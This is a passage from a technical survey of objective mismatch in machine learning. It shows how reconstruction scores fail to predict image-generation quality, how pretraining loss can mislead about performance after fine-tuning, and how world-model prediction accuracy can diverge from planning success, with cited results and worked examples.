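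Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, found a similar pattern in 13 publicly available autoencoders. Those that reconstructed validation images with less pixel error tended to have a worse gFID, with a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation between rFID and gFID was close to zero. These autoencoders differ in many ways besides capacity, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. But it shows that reconstruction scores are a poor basis for choosing among them.

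### Why extra detail makes generation harder

Suppose one code records that a picture shows a dog on grass, and a richer code also records the position of every blade. The decoder can use this detail to copy the picture more closely. But the generator has no original to copy, so it has to learn which patterns of grass occur and how they depend on the light and the rest of the scene, and then produce a consistent set of blade positions.

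For an autoregressive generator, the average loss per image splits into two parts. Let *p* be the true distribution of the codes and *q* the distribution that the generator has learned. Then

average loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

H is the *entropy*, the unpredictability of the codes, which no generator can reduce. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the generator is from the true distribution. A larger codebook allows a higher entropy. An image of 256 tokens can hold at most 2,560 bits with a codebook of 1,024 entries and 4,352 bits with 131,072 entries.

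Higher entropy can hurt because real generators have limited parameters and training time, and a more detailed code gives them more to learn. A perfect generator would have a KL of zero with any code, however high its entropy. The loss also counts every token equally, so with a photo of a dog on grass, a generator may use too much of its capacity on the grass and too little on the dog.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, showed exactly how a diffusion generator's internal width can limit its learning. The generator learns from codes with added noise, and the noise spreads in all *n* directions of an *n*-channel code. If the network's width *d* is smaller than *n*, it cannot capture at least *n* − *d* of those directions, so its average loss per channel cannot fall below (*n* − *d*)/*n*.

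To test this, they trained generators to reproduce a single image, which should be trivial.

| Width of generator | Channels in code | Lowest possible loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 768 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 384 | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 768 | 768 | 0 | 0.02 |

Doubling the number of layers made little difference, because the bottleneck was the width. Insufficient width does not explain the results of Yao and colleagues, whose codes had at most 64 channels and were much narrower than the generators. Those generators presumably could not learn the codes well with the parameters and training they had.

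### What a smaller code buys and costs

A generator with limited capacity may do better with a less detailed code. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this by training autoregressive generators with codebooks of different sizes and different amounts of computation. At about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the codebook of 1,000 entries gave much better images than the one of 131,000. The larger codebook overtook it at around 10¹⁷ operations. By 10¹⁸, the generator had learned the codes well enough that poor reconstruction became the main limit. A codebook of 16,000 entries matched or beat both at almost every amount of computation.

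Ordinary capacity control, which here means choosing the codebook size by rFID on held-out images, would have selected the largest codebook instead of the smaller one, because there was enough data to support it. The best size depends on the generator and its training budget, and neither affects rFID.

Ramanujan and colleagues also made the code easier to predict without shrinking it. While training the tokenizer, they trained a tiny autoregressive network to predict each part of the code from the parts before it, and penalised the encoder when the prediction was poor. This worsened rFID from 2.21 to 2.36 but improved gFID at all five generator sizes, from 4.90 to 4.34 with 111 million parameters and from 2.55 to 2.35 with 740 million. Too heavy a penalty made gFID worse again, because the code lost too much of the image.

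A less detailed code may make images worse in ways that automatic scores don't capture. *Visual Generation Tuning*, a 2025 study of systems that generate images from text, found that relaxing the reconstruction objective improved scores on two standard benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. Yet a version with better reconstruction still produced sharper lighting and finer textures.

### Larger tokenizers and longer training

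The size of the encoder and decoder networks is also a capacity setting. *GigaTok* (Xiong, Liew and colleagues, 2025) enlarged these networks while keeping 256 tokens per image and a codebook of 16,384 entries. Larger tokenizers had a better rFID but a worse gFID. The generator's loss on validation images also rose, although the maximum number of bits in the code had not changed. Apparently the larger encoders used the same tokens to record more complicated patterns.

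Xiong and colleagues largely solved this problem by making features inside the decoder resemble those of DINOv2, a network already trained to describe the content of images. With this constraint, growing the tokenizer from 136 million to 2.9 billion parameters improved rFID from 1.01 to 0.79 and the gFID of a small generator from 4.05 to 3.15.

Training the tokenizer for longer still caused a conflict. Over runs of 40 to 120 passes through the data, reconstruction kept improving, while gFID improved at first and then got worse. Early stopping would have helped, but only if the builder watched gFID, since the reconstruction score never signalled a good time to stop. (Longer pretraining of language models raises a similar question.)

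Measuring gFID takes a lot of compute because it requires training a generator. Xiong and colleagues needed 170 hours on 64 processors to train one with 343 million parameters, so they compared tokenizers using a generator with 111 million parameters, which took about a tenth of the compute. For three tokenizers, the trend matched that of a larger generator. The shortcut could still mislead, since Ramanujan and colleagues found that small generators often do best with less detailed codes than large ones do.

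### Aligning codes with pretrained features

Yao and colleagues applied the DINOv2 constraint to the code itself. They penalised the encoder at each position in the image where the code pointed in a different direction from the DINOv2 features. They also compared pairs of positions, so that parts of the image with similar features would have similar codes. The penalty ignored small differences, which left the encoder some freedom to record detail.

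| Channels, with alignment | rFID | gFID, small generator | gFID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.56 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | 0.23 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

With 32 channels, alignment made reconstruction somewhat worse but cut the small generator's gFID from 31.90 to 19.93. The aligned 32-channel code beat the unaligned 16-channel code on both measures, with either generator, so getting better images no longer required giving up reconstruction. Alignment raised the number of channels at which extra capacity became harmful, but going from 32 to 64 aligned channels still improved rFID and made gFID much worse.

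Later work supports both findings. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) retrained the aligned autoencoder using the released code and obtained a gFID of 2.12 with the same amount of training, almost identical to the 2.11 that Yao and colleagues reported. *AlignTok* (2025) found that loosening a similar constraint improved reconstruction but made generation slightly worse.

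### Using the pretrained features as the code

Zheng and colleagues went further and used a pretrained network, unchanged, as the encoder. They trained only a decoder to turn the network's features back into pixels, and called the result a *representation autoencoder*. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the code has 768 channels at each of 256 positions, or 196,608 numbers, as many as the original image.

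A standard large generator had a worse gFID on this code (23.08) than on a conventional compressed code (7.13). Adjusting the amount of noise in training to suit the larger code lowered gFID to 4.81. Further changes, including a wide final section that removed the width bottleneck, lowered it to 2.16. The same generator trained on raw pixels, with as many numbers per position, scored 30.56. A large code can therefore be easy to learn if its contents are well organised.

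Reconstruction quality was still a poor predictor of generation quality. Of three pretrained encoders, MAE had by far the best rFID, 0.16 compared with 0.49 for DINOv2, but DINOv2 led to the best generated images. Training the decoder on slightly noisy codes also raised rFID from 0.49 to 0.57 while lowering gFID from 4.81 to 4.28. The generator's codes always differ slightly from real ones, and a decoder trained only on real codes may handle those differences badly.

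### Amount of detail or its arrangement

These results suggest that the arrangement of a code matters as well as how much information it contains. Xu and colleagues argue that diffusion generators make new images partly by blending the codes of similar training images. An autoencoder trained only for reconstruction tends to push the codes of different images apart because this helps the decoder distinguish them, so a point halfway between two codes may decode into a meaningless image.

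They tested the idea by blending each image's code with that of a near neighbour, decoding the results and calculating their FID. Across the 13 autoencoders, this score correlated with gFID at 0.82 to 0.92. Those correlations may be slightly too high, because they compared several ways of blending on the same autoencoders and adopted the best, but even the simplest reached about 0.8.

*Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the decoder's sensitivity. The expected squared pixel error is approximately Tr(*GC*), where *G* describes how strongly the decoder magnifies errors in each direction of the code and *C* describes the size of the generator's errors.

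Suppose the decoder magnifies errors eightfold in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another. If the generator's errors have a variance of 1 in both directions, the squared pixel error is 64 + 1 = 65. If their variance is 0.25 in the sensitive direction and 4 in the other, it is 16 + 4 = 20. The code contains the same information in both cases, but ordinary diffusion training gives every direction equal weight.

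Du and colleagues tested this with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They built one code from all 23 layers they used, including early layers rich in fine detail, and another from only the last seven. The 23-layer code gave much better reconstruction but a worse gFID, 1.25 compared with 1.08 for the seven-layer code. Both gFID scores are for images generated with *guidance*, an extra steering step that usually improves image quality.

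They then passed the codes through the first linear layer of the frozen decoder and trained the generator on the output, which gave more weight to the sensitive directions. Reconstruction was identical by design, but gFID with 23 layers fell from 1.25 to 1.07. An average over six image-recognition networks also improved, so the gain did not depend on Inception alone. At least part of the penalty therefore came from how the generator learned the detail.

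The same change improved the seven-layer code's score to 0.98. That code, the less detailed of the two, still led, but by about half as much as before. Its lead was wider without guidance. As of September 2026, the trade-off remained but was smaller than in 2025.

### Training both stages together

Joint training does not by itself remove the conflict, because it usually optimizes the generator's own loss rather than gFID. If the encoder gives every image the same code, the entropy is zero and the generator can predict the code perfectly, but the code contains no information about the image. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) reports this collapse when the encoder learned from the generator's loss. Adding a loss that compared the generator's output with the image's pixels prevented the collapse and improved gFID from 8.01 to 3.32.

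Avoiding collapse does not guarantee better images. *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026) describes two attempts to train everything in a single stage. One was stable but never got its FID below 2, and the other reached about 4. The paper's main method still has two stages.

REPA-E, a 2025 system that trains the autoencoder and generator together using an alignment loss, has been more successful. Zheng and colleagues compared its gFID with that of two-stage systems after 80 and 800 passes through the data.

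| System | 80 passes | 800 passes | 800 passes, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned code, two stages | 4.29 | 2.17 | 1.35 |
| REPA-E, joint training | 3.46 | 1.70 | 1.15 |
| Representation autoencoder, two stages | 2.16 | 1.51 | 1.13 |

Joint training beat the aligned two-stage code, but the frozen pretrained encoder did at least as well as joint training. The generator used with the frozen encoder was about a quarter larger, which may explain some of the difference. The final FID gap of 0.02 is negligible, since Zheng and colleagues found that drawing equal numbers of images from each category, instead of choosing categories at random, changes FID by about 0.1.

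Researchers are still trying to combine the stages. *LDM-is-AE* (2026) trains the code and the diffusion generator in one stage and reports high image quality with less computation.

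## Pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning

Developers usually train language models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from a huge collection of text to predict each token (a short piece of text) from the ones before it. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Many then train the model against a reward model, which has its own problems as a proxy.

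The surrogate measure is the *pretraining loss*, the model's average log loss when predicting the next token of unseen text. The primary measure is the model's performance after fine-tuning, on both the new task and the general skills it already had.

Image generators leave the encoder frozen, but fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights. A model can therefore perform very well after pretraining and still lose much of its ability when its weights change. Ordinary overfitting plays a small part, because large pretraining runs often go through their text only once, so almost every example is new to the model.

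### How well loss forecasts accuracy

Pretraining loss is usually a good guide to later performance, and developers depend on it for planning. A full-size training run is too expensive to repeat, so they train small models and extrapolate. A common method first predicts the loss from the amount of computation, then predicts benchmark accuracy from the loss.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues tested this method at Apple on models with up to 17 billion parameters. An S-shaped function of the loss fit benchmark accuracy with an *R*² above 0.95. Related measures, such as the probability given to the correct answer, did about as well.

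They then tried skipping the loss and forecasting accuracy directly:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

*Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. *C* is the amount of computation, and *A* and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. For example, if *Q* is 50% and α is 0.2, ten times the computation raises *Q* to about 65%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted both methods on smaller runs and used them to predict larger ones. The direct forecasts had an average relative error of 2.0%, and the two-step forecasts had one of 6.4% to 6.7%, depending on the function that linked loss to accuracy. The second step passes on any error in the predicted loss and adds its own. If accuracy falls by 1 point for every 0.01 increase in loss, an error of 0.03 in the predicted loss alone puts the forecast off by 3 points.

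This is a forecasting error, not an objective mismatch, because the models with lower loss were still generally more accurate. But these models differed mainly in size and amount of training, and none were fine-tuned before testing.

### More pretraining, worse results

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model whose developers had published *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on a set of conversations, choosing the learning rate separately for each one.

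Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the drop was only a few percent.

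The effect depended on the task and the model. After fine-tuning to answer questions about images, OLMo-1B scored higher on that task the more pretraining it had, but did worse on physical common sense. OLMo-7B showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 3,000 tokens per parameter for the smaller model but only about 430 for the larger one, so the larger model may start to decline only with more pretraining. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

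Stopping at 2.3 trillion tokens would have helped, but ordinary early stopping would not have ended training there, because the pretrained model was still improving. To find that point, the developers would have had to fine-tune several checkpoints and compare the results. A smaller model trained on the same text would probably have reached the decline sooner, because it would have had more tokens per parameter.

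The OLMo checkpoints also differed in learning rate, which the developers had lowered during the run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with a learning rate that fell to zero. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, performance fell more in models with more pretraining.

They then fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six data sets, again tuning the learning rate. More pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at the fine-tuning task itself for only two of the data sets, but for four it made them worse at predicting ordinary web text, which means they lost more of what they had learned in pretraining.

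### Why a better model can be more fragile

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this fragility with a standard approximation. Let θ be the pretrained weights and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. After long training, the gradient at θ is close to zero, so the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is roughly

S(θ + Δ) ≈ S(θ) + ½ κ‖Δ‖²

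Here κ is the *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. In a flat region the weights can move some way without much harm, but in a sharp one even a small move is costly. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Shorter pretraining | Longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Sharpness, κ | 1 | 3 |
| Loss after a large change, ‖Δ‖² = 0.1 | 3.05 | 3.10 |
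| Loss after a small change, ‖Δ‖² = 0.01 | 3.005 | 2.965 |

The longer-trained model performs better before fine-tuning and when fine-tuning changes its weights only slightly, but worse when they change a lot. A lower learning rate keeps the change small, but the model may then not learn the new task well enough.

Springer and colleagues prove that extra pretraining can make the final result worse in a simple linear network with *d* inputs and *d* outputs. The network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². But if noise with variance γ² later disturbs the weights, the feature also adds about 2*d*γ²σ to the loss, because the weights that represent it magnify the noise.

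With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.1, the disturbance adds 2σ to the loss for each learned feature of strength σ. A feature of strength 3 is worth learning because it lowers the loss by 9 and the disturbance adds back only 6. For a feature of strength 1, the reduction is 1 and the disturbance adds 2, so learning it increases the loss. The network learns its weakest features last, so beyond some point more pretraining makes the disturbed model worse. When fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task, a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights provably delays the decline, but the model then fits the new task less well.

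The pretraining learning rate also affects sharpness. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots further at every step if λ is above 2/η. A rate of 0.1 therefore keeps training out of regions with curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss.

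*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) measured sharpness in two models whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In one of the models, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The paper describes this evidence as correlational. The falling rate is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the small models in the controlled experiments all finished at a rate of zero and still became more fragile when trained on more tokens.

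Lack of capacity is a simpler explanation for forgetting, but it can't account for all of it. A model with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to fit both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data, so the better it fits the first, the more it loses when it learns the second. In that case a smaller model would forget more. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of a billion parameters each at different learning rates. Among runs that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those with lower rates kept more of their general skills, even though capacity was the same in each comparison.

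### Equal loss, unequal transfer

An earlier result suggested that pretraining loss omits something important. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues trained language models on simplified data until their loss was about as low as possible. Models with equal loss still performed differently on later tasks, and those in flatter regions of the loss landscape tended to do better. At equal loss, larger models did better, as did models that kept training after the loss had stopped falling.

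The benefit of longer training seems to contradict catastrophic overtraining. Springer and colleagues reply that pretraining on web text rarely reaches the point where the loss stops falling, so the two results concern different situations.

Watts and colleagues have since tested the role of flatness on web text. They used *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which steers training towards flat regions. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

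Among 60-million-parameter models that had learned a programming data set equally well, fine-tuning had raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but only 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining.

Watts and colleagues found that sharpness-aware models forgot less than ordinary models with equal pretraining loss, so the benefit does not seem to come only from slower training that works like early stopping. On three of the five data sets, ordinary models became more fragile once their loss had fallen to about 3.43, while the sharpness-aware models kept improving. Early stopping would have avoided some of this fragility but left the pretraining loss higher.

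The method roughly doubles the computation per step, so on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, they used it only in a final phase of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the resulting model had a slightly lower benchmark average than the model trained without the method (42.9 compared with 43.2). After fine-tuning, it had lost 22% to 35% less of its general performance than the other model for three of the fine-tuning data sets. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the result for a fourth, made up of texts about music.

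Regularisation also did harm in earlier work on image classifiers. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained the same kind of network on ImageNet with different loss functions. Several of these were forms of regularisation, such as label smoothing, which discourages complete confidence in any answer. Many of the alternatives gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard loss. But when the researchers froze the networks and trained only a simple classifier on top for new tasks, the features learned with the standard loss worked better.

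The losses that did best on ImageNet separated its classes more sharply, but apparently preserved less of the variation within each class that other tasks need. Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the disadvantage on those tasks, so the result applies mainly to frozen features. Image codes designed for accurate reconstruction can also work poorly for training a generator.

### Penalties stronger than validation would choose

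Recent experiments on language models have found that regularisation can help later training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. The standard value is about 0.1. They pretrained five groups of models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on reasoning problems and other tasks.

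In four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the best results on the reasoning problems was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In the fifth, they were the same. For OLMo-2-1B, pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, 2.609. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but after fine-tuning both models did noticeably better than the 0.1 model, and 0.3 was the best value tested.

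More regularisation therefore helped, but a developer who chose its strength by validation loss would have used too little. In the group where Han and colleagues measured the gap between training and validation loss, stronger weight decay also narrowed that gap, so part of its effect was to reduce overfitting. But validation loss already includes the harm that overfitting does to predictions, and beyond a certain strength of weight decay, validation loss rose while performance after fine-tuning was still improving.

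Weight decay also made it easier for a simple classifier to predict a text's sentiment or topic from the model's internal features, even though pretraining had not taught the model to label either. The ImageNet losses, by contrast, had sharpened the distinctions between the training labels. This difference may explain why weight decay helped later tasks while the ImageNet losses harmed them.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. The table compares this with whichever of several schedules that lowered the rate did best on each measure. Scores are averages over benchmarks, in percentage points. *Mid-training* is an extra stage of training on selected data before fine-tuning.

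| Model | Change in loss before fine-tuning | Change in score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 (worse) | +0.3 (better) |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 (worse) | +1.1 (better) |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 (worse) | +0.7 (better) |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, then mid-training | +0.055 (worse) | +1.4 (better) |

The gains are modest but appear in every row. Yano and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each model. Lowering the learning rate during pretraining produced models that were two to three times as sharp.

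It is unclear whether these results hold for the largest models. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large or heavily overtrained models, a much lower pretraining loss may help more than easier adaptation. Their longest runs used 140 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the 3,000 at which OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning had declined.

Developers can also change fine-tuning instead of pretraining. *Loss smoothing* moves gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, and *replay* mixes some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that both reduced the damage from overtraining while keeping strong performance on the new task. Part of the harm therefore comes from the abrupt change of data, which the pretraining loss does not measure.

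### Predicting what a shopper will do next

In models of user behaviour, the model with the lower training loss can be the worse one even when the task doesn't change. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained models to predict a person's next action, such as a product search or purchase, from their earlier actions. One network turns each item into a list of numbers, and another reads the sequence and scores candidates for the next item.

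The catalogue has about 100 million items, too many to score at every training step. In the first stage of training, the model therefore only has to pick out the true next item from the items in the same batch of data. Its *in-batch loss* is

−ln [exp(*s*₊) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)]

where *s*₊ is the score of the true item and the sum covers all the candidates in the batch. In the second stage, the item network is frozen, and the other network continues training with *K* extra wrong answers drawn at random from the whole catalogue. The primary measure is how well the final model ranks the true item among the full catalogue, for which the tests used a fixed set of about 13.6 million items.

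Brüel Gabrielsson varied *K*, the number of extra wrong answers, from zero to about 2 million at five computing budgets. At the two largest budgets, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, setting *K* to zero gave the lowest in-batch loss but the worst full-catalogue ranking, and the largest *K* tested gave the best ranking. At the three smaller budgets, *K* made little difference to the ranking, and the in-batch loss was not a reliable guide to it.

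The in-batch loss is misleading because every candidate in the batch is an item that some user chose, so popular items appear often. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that this user chooses item *y* next, and *q*(*y*) the probability of drawing *y* as a candidate. The loss is lowest when exp(*s*) is proportional to *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), which cancels out an item's general popularity.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of choosing a popular phone charger next and a 1% chance of choosing a rare cable. If the charger makes up 10% of candidates and the cable 0.1%, dividing each item's chance of being chosen by its share of candidates, *q*, gives 2 for the charger and 10 for the cable. The model therefore learns to score the cable above the charger, although the user is 20 times as likely to choose the charger. That order is correct for the in-batch loss but wrong for ranking the whole catalogue. Drawing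 wrong answers evenly from the catalogue makes *q* more nearly equal for all items, so the scores move closer to the true probabilities.

At the largest budget, loss measured within validation batches ranked the models almost in the reverse order of loss measured on the full catalogue, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Brüel Gabrielsson describes the model trained without extra wrong answers as overfitting the easy in-batch task, but the conflict also appeared on this held-out data, so it is objective mismatch. The study did not test whether smaller or more heavily regularised models would avoid it, but they would still be learning the same wrong ratio. A standard correction, subtracting ln *q*(*y*) from each candidate's score during training, addresses the cause directly.

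Ranking measures calculated within the same validation batches were much better guides. One, which is higher the nearer the true item ranks to the top, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the same measure calculated over the full catalogue. A developer could therefore have found the problem with little extra work by changing the validation measure.

Combining the results from all five budgets hides the conflict, because more computation lowered both in-batch loss and full-catalogue loss, giving a correlation of 0.68 between them. Similarly, even if pretraining loss strongly predicts benchmark accuracy across models of very different sizes, it may not identify the better of two training methods at the same size.

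## World models and planners

A robot that learns purely by trial and error needs many trials, which take time and can damage it. *Model-based reinforcement learning* reduces the number of real trials by adding a first stage, in which the agent (here, the robot) records what follows each of its actions. It uses these records to train a *dynamics model*, or *world model*, to predict the next state of its surroundings from the current state and the action. The second stage uses the model in place of the real world. Either a *planner* tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, or a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, is trained on experience simulated by the model.

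The surrogate measure is usually the likelihood of one-step predictions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next state, and training raises the average log probability of the states that followed. The primary measure is the *return*, the total reward the agent collects in the real environment. The agent's actions determine which states it reaches next, so a plan can lead to states unlike any in the training data.

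### The cartpole and half-cheetah experiments

Lambert and colleagues, who coined the term "objective mismatch", studied two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, and in half-cheetah, a two-legged figure learns to run. Their planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones near them, and repeats.

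"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares likelihood with average reward over ten trials for 1,000 models trained on cartpole and 2,400 trained on half-cheetah. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. On data spread over the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear trend.

In another cartpole experiment, they trained models on data from the whole range and tested the planner after every pass through the data. The reward rose and later fell, but the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes, so early stopping on that loss would have come too late. The error on states from the agent's own runs began to rise before the reward fell, so a validation set of those states would have given a warning.

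They also altered a model to make its reward, originally 176 out of a maximum of about 180, as low as possible. An automatic search changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, with a large penalty if the validation likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, while the log-likelihood rose slightly from 4.827. Two models with almost the same likelihood can therefore lead to very different control of the cart. Because it took a deliberate search to find the bad model, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

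As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave each training example a weight proportional to e^(−*d*), where *d* is its distance from the nearest point of an expert run. An example at distance 2 counts about 14% as much as one on the expert's path. Weighting increased the reward when data sets were small, but made the results more variable when they were larger. Models trained only on points very close to the expert's path did worse because they failed when the agent strayed from it.

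The method also requires a near-optimal run in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find. Weighting examples by their reward would avoid this requirement, but it would make the model accurate mainly near the goal rather than along the route to it.

### Accuracy where it does not matter

One reason for the mismatch is that likelihood depends on accuracy everywhere in the data, including on details that don't affect the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how large this effect can be. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Twelve numbers describe the state, but six of them, such as the position of a wandering object, are irrelevant.

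One experiment added noise to a perfect simulator, sometimes mainly to the numbers relevant to the agent's task and sometimes only to the irrelevant ones. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the first and 37% with the second. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

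The planner in this experiment was designed to ignore the irrelevant numbers, so noise in them could do no harm. A real planner may not ignore them completely. Relevance also depends on the task. The ranking of the models reversed when a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was safe. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had built the world themselves, but their attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model did not work well.

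Some errors also cancel when a planner compares plans. Suppose two plans have true returns of 10 and 11. If a model predicts 15 and 16, it is wrong by 5 on both, but the planner still picks the better plan. If it predicts 10.6 and 10.4, it is wrong by only 0.6 on both, but the planner picks the worse one.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of error in models that predict a compressed code of the scene. For a set of plans with the same starting point, the average squared error is exactly the sum of the squared error in the plans' average outcome, which all the plans share, and the average squared error in how each plan's outcome differs from that average.

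In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, the error shared across plans was larger than the error that differed between them. The researchers then corrected one part at a time, using the true values. In six of the 14, correcting the differences between plans led to better choices than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so this is not a general rule. Shared errors can affect the choice in that model because the planner scores each plan by the distance between the plan's predicted code and the goal's code.

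Another test removed the part of training that keeps the codes of different scenes apart. Prediction error fell about 10,000-fold, but success also fell on every task. If all scenes have nearly the same code, the next code is easy to predict but contains little information for choosing an action. Image tokenizers can collapse in the same way.

### Choosing overrated plans

The other main cause is exploitation. In this invented example, an agent has two models of the same world and uses each to choose among four plans.

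| Plan | Share of training data | True return | Prediction of model X | Prediction of model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 33% | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 33% | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 1% | 20 | 10 | 90 |

Model X is always 10 too low, so its mean squared error is 100. Model Y is exactly right on 99% of the data and 70 too high on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.01 × 70² = 49. Y is about twice as good by the surrogate measure. But the agent chooses plan C and gets 80 when it uses X, and chooses plan D and gets 20 when it uses Y. Y leads to the worse result because its errors affect every decision, even though they occur on 1% of the data.

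The direction of the error affects which plan the agent chooses. If Y had predicted −50 for plan D, its squared error would have been the same, but the agent would have chosen C.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, put this into a formula. Let *R* be the true return and *R̂* the predicted one, *b* the best plan and *p* the plan the planner chooses. Since *R̂*(*p*) is at least as high as *R̂*(*b*),

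*R*(*b*) − *R*(*p*) ≤ [*R*(*b*) − *R̂*(*b*)] + [*R̂*(*p*) − *R*(*p*)]

The first bracket is how much the model underrates the best plan, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. For model Y, they add up to 0 + 70 = 70, and the actual loss is 60. For model X, they are 10 and −10, which add up to 0, so there is no loss. In general, the loss is at most twice the largest error on any plan the planner considers. The average error on the training data does not limit that largest error, because some of the plans may lead to states that are not in the data.

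A more thorough search makes it more likely that the planner will find an overrated plan. Suppose each plan independently has a 1% chance of being as badly overrated as plan D. A planner that considers 10 plans has about a 10% chance of meeting at least one. With 100 plans the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. (Learned rewards for language models have the same weakness.)

You et al. tested learned models on two tasks, including one in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. On that task, three models with similar validation losses succeeded 78% to 92% of the time. Across all runs, validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while accuracy on the states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. Both correlations are rough because there were only three runs of each kind.

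A simpler model is only a partial defence. You et al. point out that with a linear model, the predicted distance from the goal has a single minimum, with no other low points to mislead the planner. But if the real system is not linear, that minimum can be in the wrong place.

### Four families of remedies

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose remedies and sorts them into four categories.

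| Family | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Distribution correction | Give more weight to training examples that matter for the current policy, or correct predicted returns for the model's errors |
| Control as inference | Derive the training of the model and the policy from one problem in probability |
| Value equivalence | Require the model to predict how good the next state is, instead of all its details |
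| Differentiable planning | Pass gradients through the planner, so that the model learns from the quality of the plans |

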